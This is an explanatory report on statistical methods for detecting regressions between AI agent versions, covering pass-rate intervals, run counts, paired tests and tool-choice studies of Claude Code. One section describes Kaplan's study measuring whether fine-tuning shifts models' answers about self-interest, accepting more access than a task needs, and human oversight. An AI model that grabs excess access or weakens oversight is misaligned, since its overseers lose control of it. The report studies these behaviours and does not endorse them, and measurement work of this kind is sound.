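Outcome consistency is high when repeated runs of a task end the same way, even if the model fails each time. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, completed 20.5% of its runs but scored 0.76 because it kept failing the same tasks, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents (12.9%) tied for the highest outcome consistency (0.84).

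The clearest comparison between two versions comes from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Same order of actions | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Similar cost and time | 0.811 | 0.840 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, and every measure of consistency rose a little. The 0.034 increase in outcome consistency is too small to mean much, because with 26 tasks, a single task that goes from three successes in five runs to five in five adds 0.037.

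Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Its reliability score combines consistency with robustness and how well a model judges its own chances of success. For consistency alone, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall score of 0.61 on GAIA, against 0.84 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed structure makes consistent behavior easier. GAIA agents also browse the live web, so some of the variation may come from the pages rather than the model.

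Over the two years, accuracy improved a lot and consistency only slightly. Agents tended to choose a similar mix of actions from run to run, but the order varied. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways.

This is not necessarily a failure of the newer models. The older ones ran at temperature 0, but the reasoning models ran at their providers' default settings, which may have added randomness. Improvement can also temporarily lower outcome consistency. If a model used to fail a task every time and now solves it three times in five, it has improved, but its consistency score on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.04.

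In *New Paper*, the blog post about the first draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will follow that line, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

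The measurements end in mid-2026 and don't cover the models released that autumn. A newer model may vary less between runs than the one it replaces, but the results so far give no reason to assume so. A tester who ran the old version 20 times per task should run the new one at least 20 times per task and calculate its variation from those runs.

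## When is a difference between two versions more than chance?

Suppose the old version books Dave's meeting correctly in 18 of 20 runs and the new version in 16. This drop in the pass rate from 90% to 80% could be a regression or chance, because models vary between identical runs. If both versions really succeeded 85% of the time, the old one would still come out ahead by two or more runs about a quarter of the time. A tester therefore needs to know how large a gap chance could produce and how many runs it would take to rule chance out.

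### An interval for a pass rate

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true pass rate. Testers usually use a 95% interval, which is calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. The simplest formula works badly when there are few runs or the rate is near 100%. If all ten of ten runs succeed, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though the model could still fail in later runs.

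Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for regression testing of agents, uses the Wilson interval instead:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Successful runs | Pass rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
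| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

With 20 runs of each version, the intervals for 90% and 80% overlap so much that we can tell little about which version is better. With 200 runs each, they barely touch. Two versions may still differ when their intervals overlap somewhat, and a direct test of the difference is more likely to detect this than comparing the intervals by eye. The same formula works for any yes-or-no measure, such as the share of runs in which the model looks Dave up.

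### How many runs it takes

Before starting, the tester can work out how many runs a comparison needs. This depends on the size of the drop worth catching and on two error rates. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of reporting a drop when there is none, and to ask for a 90% chance of catching a real one, which statisticians call 90% power. For pass rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number is

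runs per version = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% error rate when the test counts only drops, not improvements, and the 1.282 corresponds to 90% power. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 8.56 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 214 runs of each version. With 20 runs of each, the tester would catch that drop less than a quarter of the time.

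| Fall from 90% to | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18 |
| 70% | 64 |
| 80% | 214 |
| 85% | 745 |
| 88% | about 4,190 |

A few dozen runs are enough to detect a collapse in performance, but detecting a small change takes many more, because halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

Bhardwaj gives a lower figure of about 100 runs for detecting a ten-point drop with the same error rates. The formula allows for changes in either direction, which raises the number, but it also assumes that the new version's results vary no more than the old one's. It gives about 190 runs when the old version's pass rate is 90%, and about 100 only when that rate is about 95%. Even then, detecting a fall to 85% takes about 150 runs per version. A figure near 100 does suit checking one version against a fixed standard of 90%, which takes fewer runs because the standard, unlike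 the old version's measured pass rate, has no uncertainty.

### Ten runs of one prompt are not ten prompts

These figures assume independent runs. Repeating the Dave prompt 214 times shows how a version handles that prompt, but not how it schedules meetings in general, since a prompt that happens to be easy will be easy all 214 times.

Most test suites have several prompts and run each one several times. How much the repeats add depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between prompts. If ρ is 1, each prompt either always passes or always fails, and ten runs of it tell the tester no more than one. If ρ is 0, repeating a prompt is as good as writing a new one. With m runs per prompt, the number of runs needed grows by a factor of

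1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For ten runs per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so running 20 prompts ten times each gives only as much information as about 36 independent runs. Telling 90% from 80% then takes 1,177 runs instead of 214, or about 118 prompts run ten times each.

A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, the set of research questions described earlier, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. Most models were run 64 times on each question. The paper's first formula for the error of an average still treats every run as independent, which would make the results look more precise than they are. A later formula separates the two sources of variation and agrees with the correction above.

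That later formula also shows how best to divide a fixed number of runs between prompts and repeats. With 400 runs, testing 100 prompts four times each gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) 68% lower than testing ten prompts 40 times each. Mustahsan and colleagues assumed a ρ of about 0.83 for this example, higher than any they measured, but at 0.5 the reduction is still 65%. A tester who can write more good prompts should usually do that before adding repeats.

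However, an accuracy gain can be trustworthy even when ρ falls, so Mustahsan and colleagues go too far in advising that a gain be trusted only if ρ also rises. For example, if an old version always passes half the prompts and always fails the rest, and a new version passes each prompt 90% of the time, the new version is clearly better even though ρ drops from 1 to 0.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the same statistic to differences between agent configurations on a single task. If ρ is the share of variation that comes from the configurations, a comparison based on n runs of each has a reliability of nρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes four runs of each configuration if configurations account for half the variation, and 36 if they account for a tenth. Successive versions of one model may be quite similar, so comparing them is likely to take more runs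 than comparing two unrelated agents.

### Counting flips on the same prompts

The correction for repeats matters most when each version is tested on different prompts. If both versions are tested on the same prompts, the tester can compare their results prompt by prompt, and the difficulty of each prompt largely cancels out.

In the simplest case, each version attempts each prompt once. Prompts that both versions pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. The evidence is in the flips, where one version passes and the other fails. If the versions were equally good, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, like heads and tails. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which computes

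(|a − b| − 1)² ÷ (a + b),

where a is the number of prompts that only the old version passes and b the number that only the new one passes. Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here are three invented comparisons on 100 prompts:

| | Mostly one-way flips | Many flips both ways | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 80 | 72 | 81 |
| Only old passes | 10 | 18 | 9 |
| Only new passes | 2 | 10 | 9 |
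| Both fail | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Old score | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New score | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| McNemar value | 4.08 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

The score falls from 90% to 82% in both of the first two columns. In the first, 10 of the 12 flips go against the new version, which is reasonable evidence of a regression because a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided only 4% of the time. In the second, 18 of the 28 flips do, which is weak evidence because a coin would give a split at least that lopsided 18% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would compare only the totals, 90 passes against 82, so its result would be the same for both columns, that the drop could be due to chance.

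The numbers in the last column are exactly what to expect from two identical versions that each have a 90% chance of passing each prompt. They could also come from two versions that score alike but fail different tasks, which would matter to a user whose task is among the nine that broke. With a single attempt per prompt, the tester can't tell which explanation is right.

Repeated runs can show whether a prompt's result has really changed. If the old version passes a prompt in ten runs out of ten and the new one in none, the change is real, even if an opposite change on another prompt leaves the total the same. McNemar's test takes only one result per prompt from each version, so with repeated runs the tester should instead calculate each prompt's change in pass rate and average those changes. The standard error is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number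 of prompts. Suppose the pass rate drops by an average of 6 points over 50 prompts, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is 2.8 points and the 95% interval runs from a drop of about 0.5 points to one of 11.5, so the drop is probably real but could be tiny.

Flips can also occur between kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorizing an action. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose measuring the share of requests for which a new version chooses a different kind of outcome. They don't treat a change as a failure in itself, since the new outcome may be better, but use it to find requests that someone should review.

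### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Ordinary software tests either pass or fail. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict for agents, "inconclusive", and chooses among the three by comparing the Wilson interval for the agent's pass rate with a minimum acceptable rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

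If the minimum success rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, because the interval for its success rate runs from 79% to 96%. An agent that succeeds in 90 of 100 runs also gets an inconclusive verdict. At 180 of 200, the observed rate is still 90%, but the lower end of the interval rises to 85.1%, so the agent passes. Bhardwaj sends inconclusive cases to a person instead of automatically blocking the release, which is sensible when the alternative may be another hundred runs.

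Bhardwaj fails a new version only if its drop in performance is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the tester has chosen. The second condition prevents alarms over real but trivial changes, but it also undermines the promised 90% power. If the true drop and the minimum are both ten points, chance will make the observed drop smaller than ten about half the time, so the rule would catch the regression only about half the time, however many runs the tester does. The tester can avoid this by setting the minimum well below the drop that the test is meant to catch.

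### Stopping early

Running every test hundreds of times can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that one regression check with 50 scenarios, run 100 times each at $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, would cost $25,000 to $75,000. A sequential test lowers the cost by checking the evidence after every run and stopping once it is strong enough. Checking an ordinary test this way would cause extra false alarms, because each check is another chance for a random streak to seem meaningful. The sequential probability ratio test, developed by Abraham Wald, sets its stopping points to allow for the repeated checks.

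Suppose the tester wants to know whether the pass rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%, with the usual 5% and 10% error rates. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero:

```
each success    subtract 0.118    (log of 0.8/0.9)
each failure    add 0.693         (log of 0.2/0.1)

score reaches -2.25    stop: pass
score reaches  2.89    stop: fail
```

Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row are enough for a fail. When results are mixed, each failure cancels out about six successes. If the true rate is either 90% or 80%, the test stops after about 54 runs on average, roughly half as many as a fixed-length test against the same standard needs. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 52 runs at 90% and 34 at 80%, but the 34 doesn't follow from the formula, which gives about 54 at both rates. A true rate of 85% takes longest, close to 80 runs on average, because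 the successes and failures nearly cancel out.

The sequential test compares the new version with a fixed number and doesn't account for uncertainty in that number. If the 90% comes from 20 runs of the old version, the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

### A claim of 86% detection

Bhardwaj reports 7,605 runs of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on shopping, customer support and coding tasks. The runs cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, so the tasks were much simpler than those in the cost estimate, which cost $5 to $15 per run. Bhardwaj used most of the runs to describe how the models behave. A second experiment used four of the models to compare ways of detecting a change.

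One of those ways is a behavioral fingerprint, a set of 14 numbers that the software computes from each trace. They cover, among other things, how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it hit errors and recovered, and how much the run cost. A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprint differs between two sets of runs.

| Method | New runs per check | Reported detection |
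|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs, pass/fail | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential test, pass/fail | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using recorded traces | 0 | 94% |

It's unclear what the fingerprints had to detect, because Bhardwaj doesn't describe any change made to the agents. Every model passed all of its runs, so the pass/fail tests correctly found no drop in the pass rate. "Detection" here means noticing any difference in behavior, including longer answers or a different number of steps. If the two sets of runs came from the same unchanged agent, the 86% detection rate would be the rate of false alarms.

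Bhardwaj lists experiments with deliberately introduced regressions as still "in preparation". Until they appear, there is no evidence that fingerprints can find harmful changes or tell them from harmless ones. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since a chart caption and one passage give about 79% where the table gives 86%.

The sequential test's savings also depended on no run failing, which let it always stop at its minimum of 22 runs. An agent that passes 90% of the time would usually need more than twice as many. The full system made no new runs, but testers have to run a new version before they can compare it, as Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the paper.

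The idea could still be useful for studying tool use. A tester could use a fingerprint to detect in a few runs that a new version makes extra calls, but would have to read the traces to decide whether those calls matter.

### Testing a version against itself

A tester can measure how often a method raises false alarms by giving it two sets of runs from the same version. Any difference it reports must be due to chance or a fault in the pipeline. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice before trusting a scale.

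Kaplan tested whether training on bad medical advice changes how two small open-weight models answer unrelated questions, such as whether they would accept more access than a task needs. Kaplan took two independent samples of answers to every question from each combination of model, training and settings. Across 40 such combinations, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the questions about self-interest. The 95% intervals for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which matches the expected error rate of 5%. They wrongly excluded zero in one of 40 cases on questions about human oversight and in none on harmful requests.

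The 30 questions about self-interest each had six wordings. To calculate the intervals, Kaplan repeatedly drew random sets of questions, keeping each question's six wordings together because answers to different wordings of the same question are not independent. Treating the wordings as 180 separate questions would have made the intervals too narrow and probably caused more false alarms.

The method also calculates the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and up to 11 points for one whose answers varied more. Halving this limit takes four times as many questions. A better grader would barely have helped, because the grading model caused only 2% to 16% of the variability and most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness. When a comparison finds no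 change, a tester should report this limit with the result, because the test may have been too small to detect one.

These were chat questions, but a pipeline that tests tool calls can use the same check. Before testing the new version, the tester runs the old one in two separate batches and puts them through the full comparison, including the graders. To estimate the false alarm rate, the tester can also repeatedly split stored runs of the old version into random halves and compare them. Separate batches are still needed because halves of one batch share the same server and day. Kaplan found that results from one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and advises against treating differences of that size as evidence that the model changed.

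### Checking many things at once

Two false alarms in 40 comparisons are harmless if the tester expects them, but they are misleading when someone compares two versions on 40 measures and reports only the two significant differences. With a 5% error rate and 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A tester can easily make 20 comparisons by checking each tool separately, or each of the 20 kinds of software in Ong and Vikati's test of Claude Code.

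Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole set to 5%. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons left at each step. With four comparisons, it could go like this:

```
p-value    limit              verdict
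0.004      0.05/4 = 0.0125    real difference
0.015      0.05/3 = 0.0167    real difference
0.030      0.05/2 = 0.025     not established; stop here
0.200                         not established
```

Without the correction, the third comparison would also have counted as a change. But the correction requires more runs. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0025, and a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% at that level takes about 418 runs per version instead of 214.

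It is often more efficient to choose a few main measures in advance, use the rest to look for leads, and test any lead again with new runs. Kaplan did this after a preliminary study of seven traits, in which the overall score didn't change but two traits seemed to shift. Kaplan retested those two with new questions. The shift in self-interest remained but shrank from about 18 points to 12. Some shrinkage is normal, because when a trait is picked for its large change, part of that change is probably due to chance.

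### Finding the tasks that got worse

Average accuracy can rise while some tasks get worse, and knowing in advance which tasks are at risk would save a lot of work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which questions the old model had answered correctly but the new one would get wrong. They studied six updates of open-weight models, such as Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, all of which raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 points.

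Some of their signals came from one model, such as the new version's confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, for instance by measuring how much less probability one assigned to the other's answer. The new version's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler math, while the comparisons added more for harder math and for code. The best signal also depended on the update, and combining several rarely beat using the best one alone.

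Confidence was also of limited use. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranked a question whose answer got worse above one whose answer didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly, but only 0.59 to 0.63 on the full set. The full-set score is more relevant to real use, where nobody knows in advance which of the old answers were correct.

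Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Of the three cases they describe in detail, only one showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and used no tools. The signals also require the models' internal probabilities, which commercial services mostly don't provide, so someone comparing tool calls in two commercial models still has to run the prompts.

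A single task that goes from passing to failing is weak evidence of a problem, and an overall average may hide one. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) instead examines groups of similar tasks, called slices. It uses logs of a coding agent's attempts to fix 500 real software bugs. The measures for each attempt include how much of its effort the agent spent on testing, how often those tests failed and whether it kept editing the same file. A search algorithm then formed slices of 5 to 19 bugs on which the agent had behaved similarly and had mostly succeeded or mostly failed.

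They examined two changes of model and two changes to the agent's prompt:

| Change | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting a fix | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for tool calls | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

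The new format for tool calls raised the share of fixed bugs by almost 25 percentage points, but the agent did worse on a fifth of the bug groups. To find these groups, the method runs the changed agent on only one to four bugs from each group and ranks the groups by how much the agent's behavior and failures have changed. Muse and colleagues report that this found the worsened groups sooner than checking groups in random order.

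The counts of worsened groups are probably too high, though. Muse and colleagues label a group as worse if its failure rate rises at all, so one extra failure among five bugs is enough, and they don't test whether chance could explain the rise. They also put bugs together partly because the old version had fixed all of them, and a group with a perfect score can only stay the same or get worse. Some of those successes will have been lucky, so even the old version might do worse on a second attempt. A tester could allow for this by forming the groups from one batch of old-version runs and comparing the new version with a second batch.

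## What changed in tool choice when the same prompts were run on successive models?

In February 2026, Ong and Vikati ran the same prompts through Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tracked which software the agent picked. In July, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* added results for Opus 4.8 and for Fable 5, then the most powerful Claude model on general release. The main claim of the two studies is that newer models more often write their own code instead of adopting an existing product.

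Ong and Vikati work at Amplifying, which charges software makers to test how often coding agents choose their products and to help raise that number, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents' preferences matter and can change. It also published the prompts, raw responses and labels from February, so anyone can check the counts.

### From prompt to label

The four projects were new and nearly empty: a project-management site built with Next.js (a framework for web applications), a data-processing service in Python, an invoicing app that runs in the browser, and a small command-line program. Each of the 20 kinds of software had five differently worded prompts. Not every kind suits every project, since a command-line program doesn't need a library of buttons and menus, so the projects got 100, 65, 85 and 20 prompts respectively. Running each of the 270 combinations of prompt and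 project three times gave 810 responses per model.

No prompt named a product, but some implied that the user wanted one. Amplifying's *What Claude Code Picks*, the page that accompanies the February data, lists "what feature flag service should i use", which leaves less room for custom code than "add feature flags" does. Every model got the same prompts, so the wording affects the overall amount of custom code more than the comparison between models.

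Between prompts, a script restored the project with two Git commands:

```
git checkout .     # undo changes to existing files
git clean -fd      # delete new files and folders
```

The commands don't touch files that Git is set to ignore. In JavaScript projects these usually include the folder of installed packages, so remnants of an earlier answer could have survived there. Ong and Vikati found contamination in June's runs of the Python project and had to collect them again, but they don't explain what went wrong.

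The main pick that Claude extracted from each February response can be arbitrary. In one of Ong and Vikati's examples, Claude Code answers a request for a database by recommending PostgreSQL with Drizzle, a library for working with databases from code, and the main pick is recorded as Drizzle.

Ong and Vikati checked 50 labels by hand and judged about 85% of them correct. With a sample that small, the true figure could be from 73% to 92%. They also reviewed 50 responses labeled as custom code and found that about 80% were clear cases of Claude Code building something from scratch. Labeling errors distort a comparison between models less if they are equally common for every model, but Ong and Vikati don't report accuracy for each model.

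They also compared three runs of the same model with the same prompt and project. All three picks matched in 73% of cases, two matched in 25%, and all three differed in 2.5%. Any two runs of one model would therefore disagree about 19% of the time. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) similarly found that a later model, Sonnet 5, changed its top pick on about 21% of prompts between two identical runs. A tester who runs each prompt once on an old and a new version should expect roughly a fifth of the picks to differ even if nothing has changed.

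### A climb or a step?

Ong and Vikati write that custom code's share of picks "climbs with every model generation." They don't list the custom-code counts for the three older models, but their February percentages imply 77, 83 and 92, which add up to their reported total of 252. The intervals below are Wilson intervals and assume independent responses.

| Model | Tested | Custom code | All picks | Share | 95% interval |
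|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | February | 77 | 699 | 11.0% | 8.9% to 13.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | February | 83 | 702 | 11.8% | 9.6% to 14.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | February | 92 | 672 | 13.7% | 11.3% to 16.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | June | not given | not given | 20.5% | – |
| Fable 5 | June | 163 | 761 | 21.4% | 18.7% to 24.5% |

The shares rise with each model, but the early increases are small. If Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were equally likely to build, a gap at least as large as theirs would still appear about 13% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also belongs to a smaller, cheaper line of models, so only the three Opus models are strictly successive versions.

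The later rise is much less likely to be due to chance. If the responses were independent, a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 would appear by chance less than once in 7,000 comparisons. They aren't independent, because each prompt was run three times. In the worst case, where the three runs always give the same answer, the probability rises to about 3%. That is still low, and Opus 4.8 was at almost the same level as Fable 5. The results look more like a flat stretch followed by a jump than a steady rise.

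Ong and Vikati say that the rise also holds within categories, and give these shares of custom code:

| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Observability | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Authentication | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
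| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

Only caching (keeping results for reuse) and observability (logging and error tracking) rose with each successive model. Email ended about where it started. Feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) peaked with Opus 4.6.

Caching is the best evidence for the claim. The percentages in the February report correspond to 0 custom caches in 28 picks for Sonnet 4.5, 6 in 22 for Opus 4.5 and 9 in 27 for Opus 4.6. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though caching is the clearest case out of 20 categories. The overall share of custom code barely changed in February because it fell in email and authentication while rising in caching.

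Two answers to the "add caching" prompt for the Python project received different labels, although both involved the same two parts. Sonnet 4.5's answer, labeled "Redis", proposed adding Redis, a separate program that stores data in memory, with a simple cache inside the application as a fallback. Fable 5's answer, labeled "custom code", was a simple cache inside the application, with a note that Redis could replace it once the service ran as several processes. Fable 5 named Redis as a later replacement for all 16 of its custom caches, and it named a product to switch to in about a third of its custom builds of any kind.

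### One count, two percentages

February's report gave the custom-code shares of the first three models as 9.5%, 10.2% and 11.4%. The July report gave 11.0%, 11.8% and 13.7% for the same models. The counts hadn't changed. In February, Ong and Vikati divided by all 810 responses, and in July they divided by the responses with an identifiable pick:

```
             custom    of all responses    of identifiable picks
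Sonnet 4.5     77       77/810 =  9.5%       77/699 = 11.0%
Opus 4.5       83       83/810 = 10.2%       83/702 = 11.8%
Opus 4.6       92       92/810 = 11.4%       92/672 = 13.7%
Fable 5       163      163/810 = 20.1%      163/761 = 21.4%
```

The February report also mixed the two methods. It gave 12% as the overall share of custom code, which is higher than the share it gave for any of the three models. Comparing February's 11.4% for Opus 4.6 with July's 21.4% for Fable 5 gives a rise of 10 points, but using either method for both reports gives a rise of 7.7 or 8.8.

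For feature flags, the choice of denominator even changes the direction of the result. Opus 4.6 gave an identifiable pick in only 23 of its 45 responses, and 18 of those picks were custom code. Fable 5 gave a pick in all 45 of its responses, and 32 were custom code. Custom code therefore fell from 78% to 71% of picks but rose from 40% to 71% of responses.

Both methods are legitimate, but they measure different things. The share of picks measures what the agent chooses when it makes a pick, and the share of responses measures how often a developer who types the prompt gets custom code. If a model stops asking questions and does the work instead, custom code's share of responses can rise while its share of picks stays the same. In February, 136 of the 357 responses without a pick were clarifying questions and 68 were requests for permission.

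The switch from asking to acting also raises the overall share of picks where the model builds the tool itself. Models tend to build their own feature flags, and feature flags made up a larger part of Fable 5's picks than of February's. With February's mix of categories, Fable 5's overall share would be about 19%, so the change in mix accounts for around two points of the rise.

### What else changed between February and June

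Custom code jumped between the three older models, tested in February, and Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, tested in June. Ong and Vikati regard the close match between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as their strongest evidence, because both have training data up to January 2026, while the older three have data up to August 2025. They conclude that the tendency to write custom code belongs to the generation of models. But anything else that changed between February and June would also have affected only the newer two.

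Claude Code is the most obvious candidate. The February report names version 2.1.39, but the July report gives no version for the June runs. According to *Claude Code vs Codex CLI 2026* (2026), the current version on June 5 was 2.1.165, so unless Amplifying kept the February version, it tested the newer models in a different version of Claude Code. The system prompt can also change. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026) quotes an opening line for Sonnet 4.5 that introduces the model as "Claude Code", and one for Opus 4.6 that calls it "a Claude agent". nilenso presents these lines as a history, so the change may have come with a new release of Claude Code or with the new model.

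In the sample answers about caching, Sonnet 4.5 begins by asking for permission to modify the files, while Fable 5 reports that the cache is finished and tested. The newer model may be more willing to act without asking, or Claude Code may have had broader permissions in June. This could affect the share of custom code, because an agent that only proposes a plan can recommend any service, while one that has to deliver working code can't open an account with the service. In one response, Fable 5 explained that it had written the sign-in code itself because Supabase, a hosted database and sign-in service, needs an account and keys that only the user can create.

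The labeling may have changed too. Ong and Vikati's (2026) summary of *What Fable Actually Chooses* describes the responses of all five models as "hand-extracted". Claude labeled the February responses, yet the shares for the first three models match February's counts exactly. The most likely explanation is that people labeled only the June responses. A person and a model may disagree about what counts as custom code, and with an error rate of 15% in February, a change of labeler could noticeably shift the shares.

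Running Opus 4.6 again with the June setup would help separate these explanations. If it still chose custom code about 14% of the time, the newer models would explain the rise. If it chose custom code about 20% of the time, the cause would be the harness, the permissions or the labeling. The test would take about 20 hours for 810 responses, at February's average of 88 seconds each. Amplifying's list of published studies doesn't include such a test. Without one, the February caching results are good evidence that models differ in how readily they choose custom code, but the larger rise in the overall share could have come from the model, the setup or both.

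### Products that gained and lost ground

The fall of Prisma is easier to interpret because it happened within the February study, with one version of Claude Code. Prisma and Drizzle are competing JavaScript libraries for working with databases. On the Next.js project, the five prompts about such libraries produced these picks:

| Model | Prisma | Drizzle |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11 of 14 (79%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
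| Opus 4.5 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 (0%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |

The counts are small, but a reversal from 11 of 14 to 0 of 15 would happen by chance only about once in 100,000 comparisons. The reversal mostly held in June, when Fable 5 picked Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once, though Opus 4.8 still chose Prisma on some prompts. These results all come from one project, so they are weak evidence of what the models would do in an application that already uses Prisma.

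Python had a similar reversal. For background jobs (work that a program does outside the user's request), Sonnet 4.5 picked only Celery, a long-established library. Opus 4.6 never picked Celery and most often used a simpler feature built into FastAPI, the project's web framework.

In February, Ong and Vikati called this pattern a "recency gradient", meaning that newer models pick newer software, and suggested that more recent training data caused it. Their July report makes that explanation less likely because it lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for all three models. The models could still have seen different amounts of material about Drizzle, or later stages of training could have changed their preferences.

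The June results also include a move in the other direction. In February, SQLModel made up 72% of the models' picks for the Python project's database library. In June, Fable 5 chose SQLAlchemy, the older library that SQLModel is built on, 73% of the time.

Across all categories, Ong and Vikati compare Fable 5's most common pick with the most common pick of the three February models combined. They leave out one category because its result depends on the mix of projects. Of the other 19, 13 kept the same top pick and six changed:

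| Category | Top pick in February | Fable 5's top pick | Same pick in all three February runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State management | Zustand, 57 of 88 | TanStack Query, 16 of 30 | 87% |
| Forms and validation | React Hook Form, 39 of 75 | custom code, 14 of 29 | 73% |
| Caching | Redis, 32 of 77 | custom code, 16 of 28 | 47% |
| Database libraries | SQLModel, 29 of 83 | Drizzle, 13 of 29 | 60% |
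| Background jobs | BullMQ, 14 of 55 | ARQ, 5 of 17 | 47% |
| Real-time updates | custom code, 15 of 72 | server-sent events, 12 of 30 | 40% |

The last column shows how often a February model repeated its pick across identical runs. In four of the six categories, it did so 60% of the time or less, so the top pick was unstable even without a change of model.

Two of the six changes are also partly artifacts of combining programming languages. SQLModel works only with Python and Drizzle only with JavaScript, so Drizzle could not have replaced SQLModel in any project. BullMQ and ARQ are also split by language. For background jobs, Fable 5 wrote custom code six times and picked ARQ five times, so custom code should be its top pick under the rule Ong and Vikati apply elsewhere in the table.

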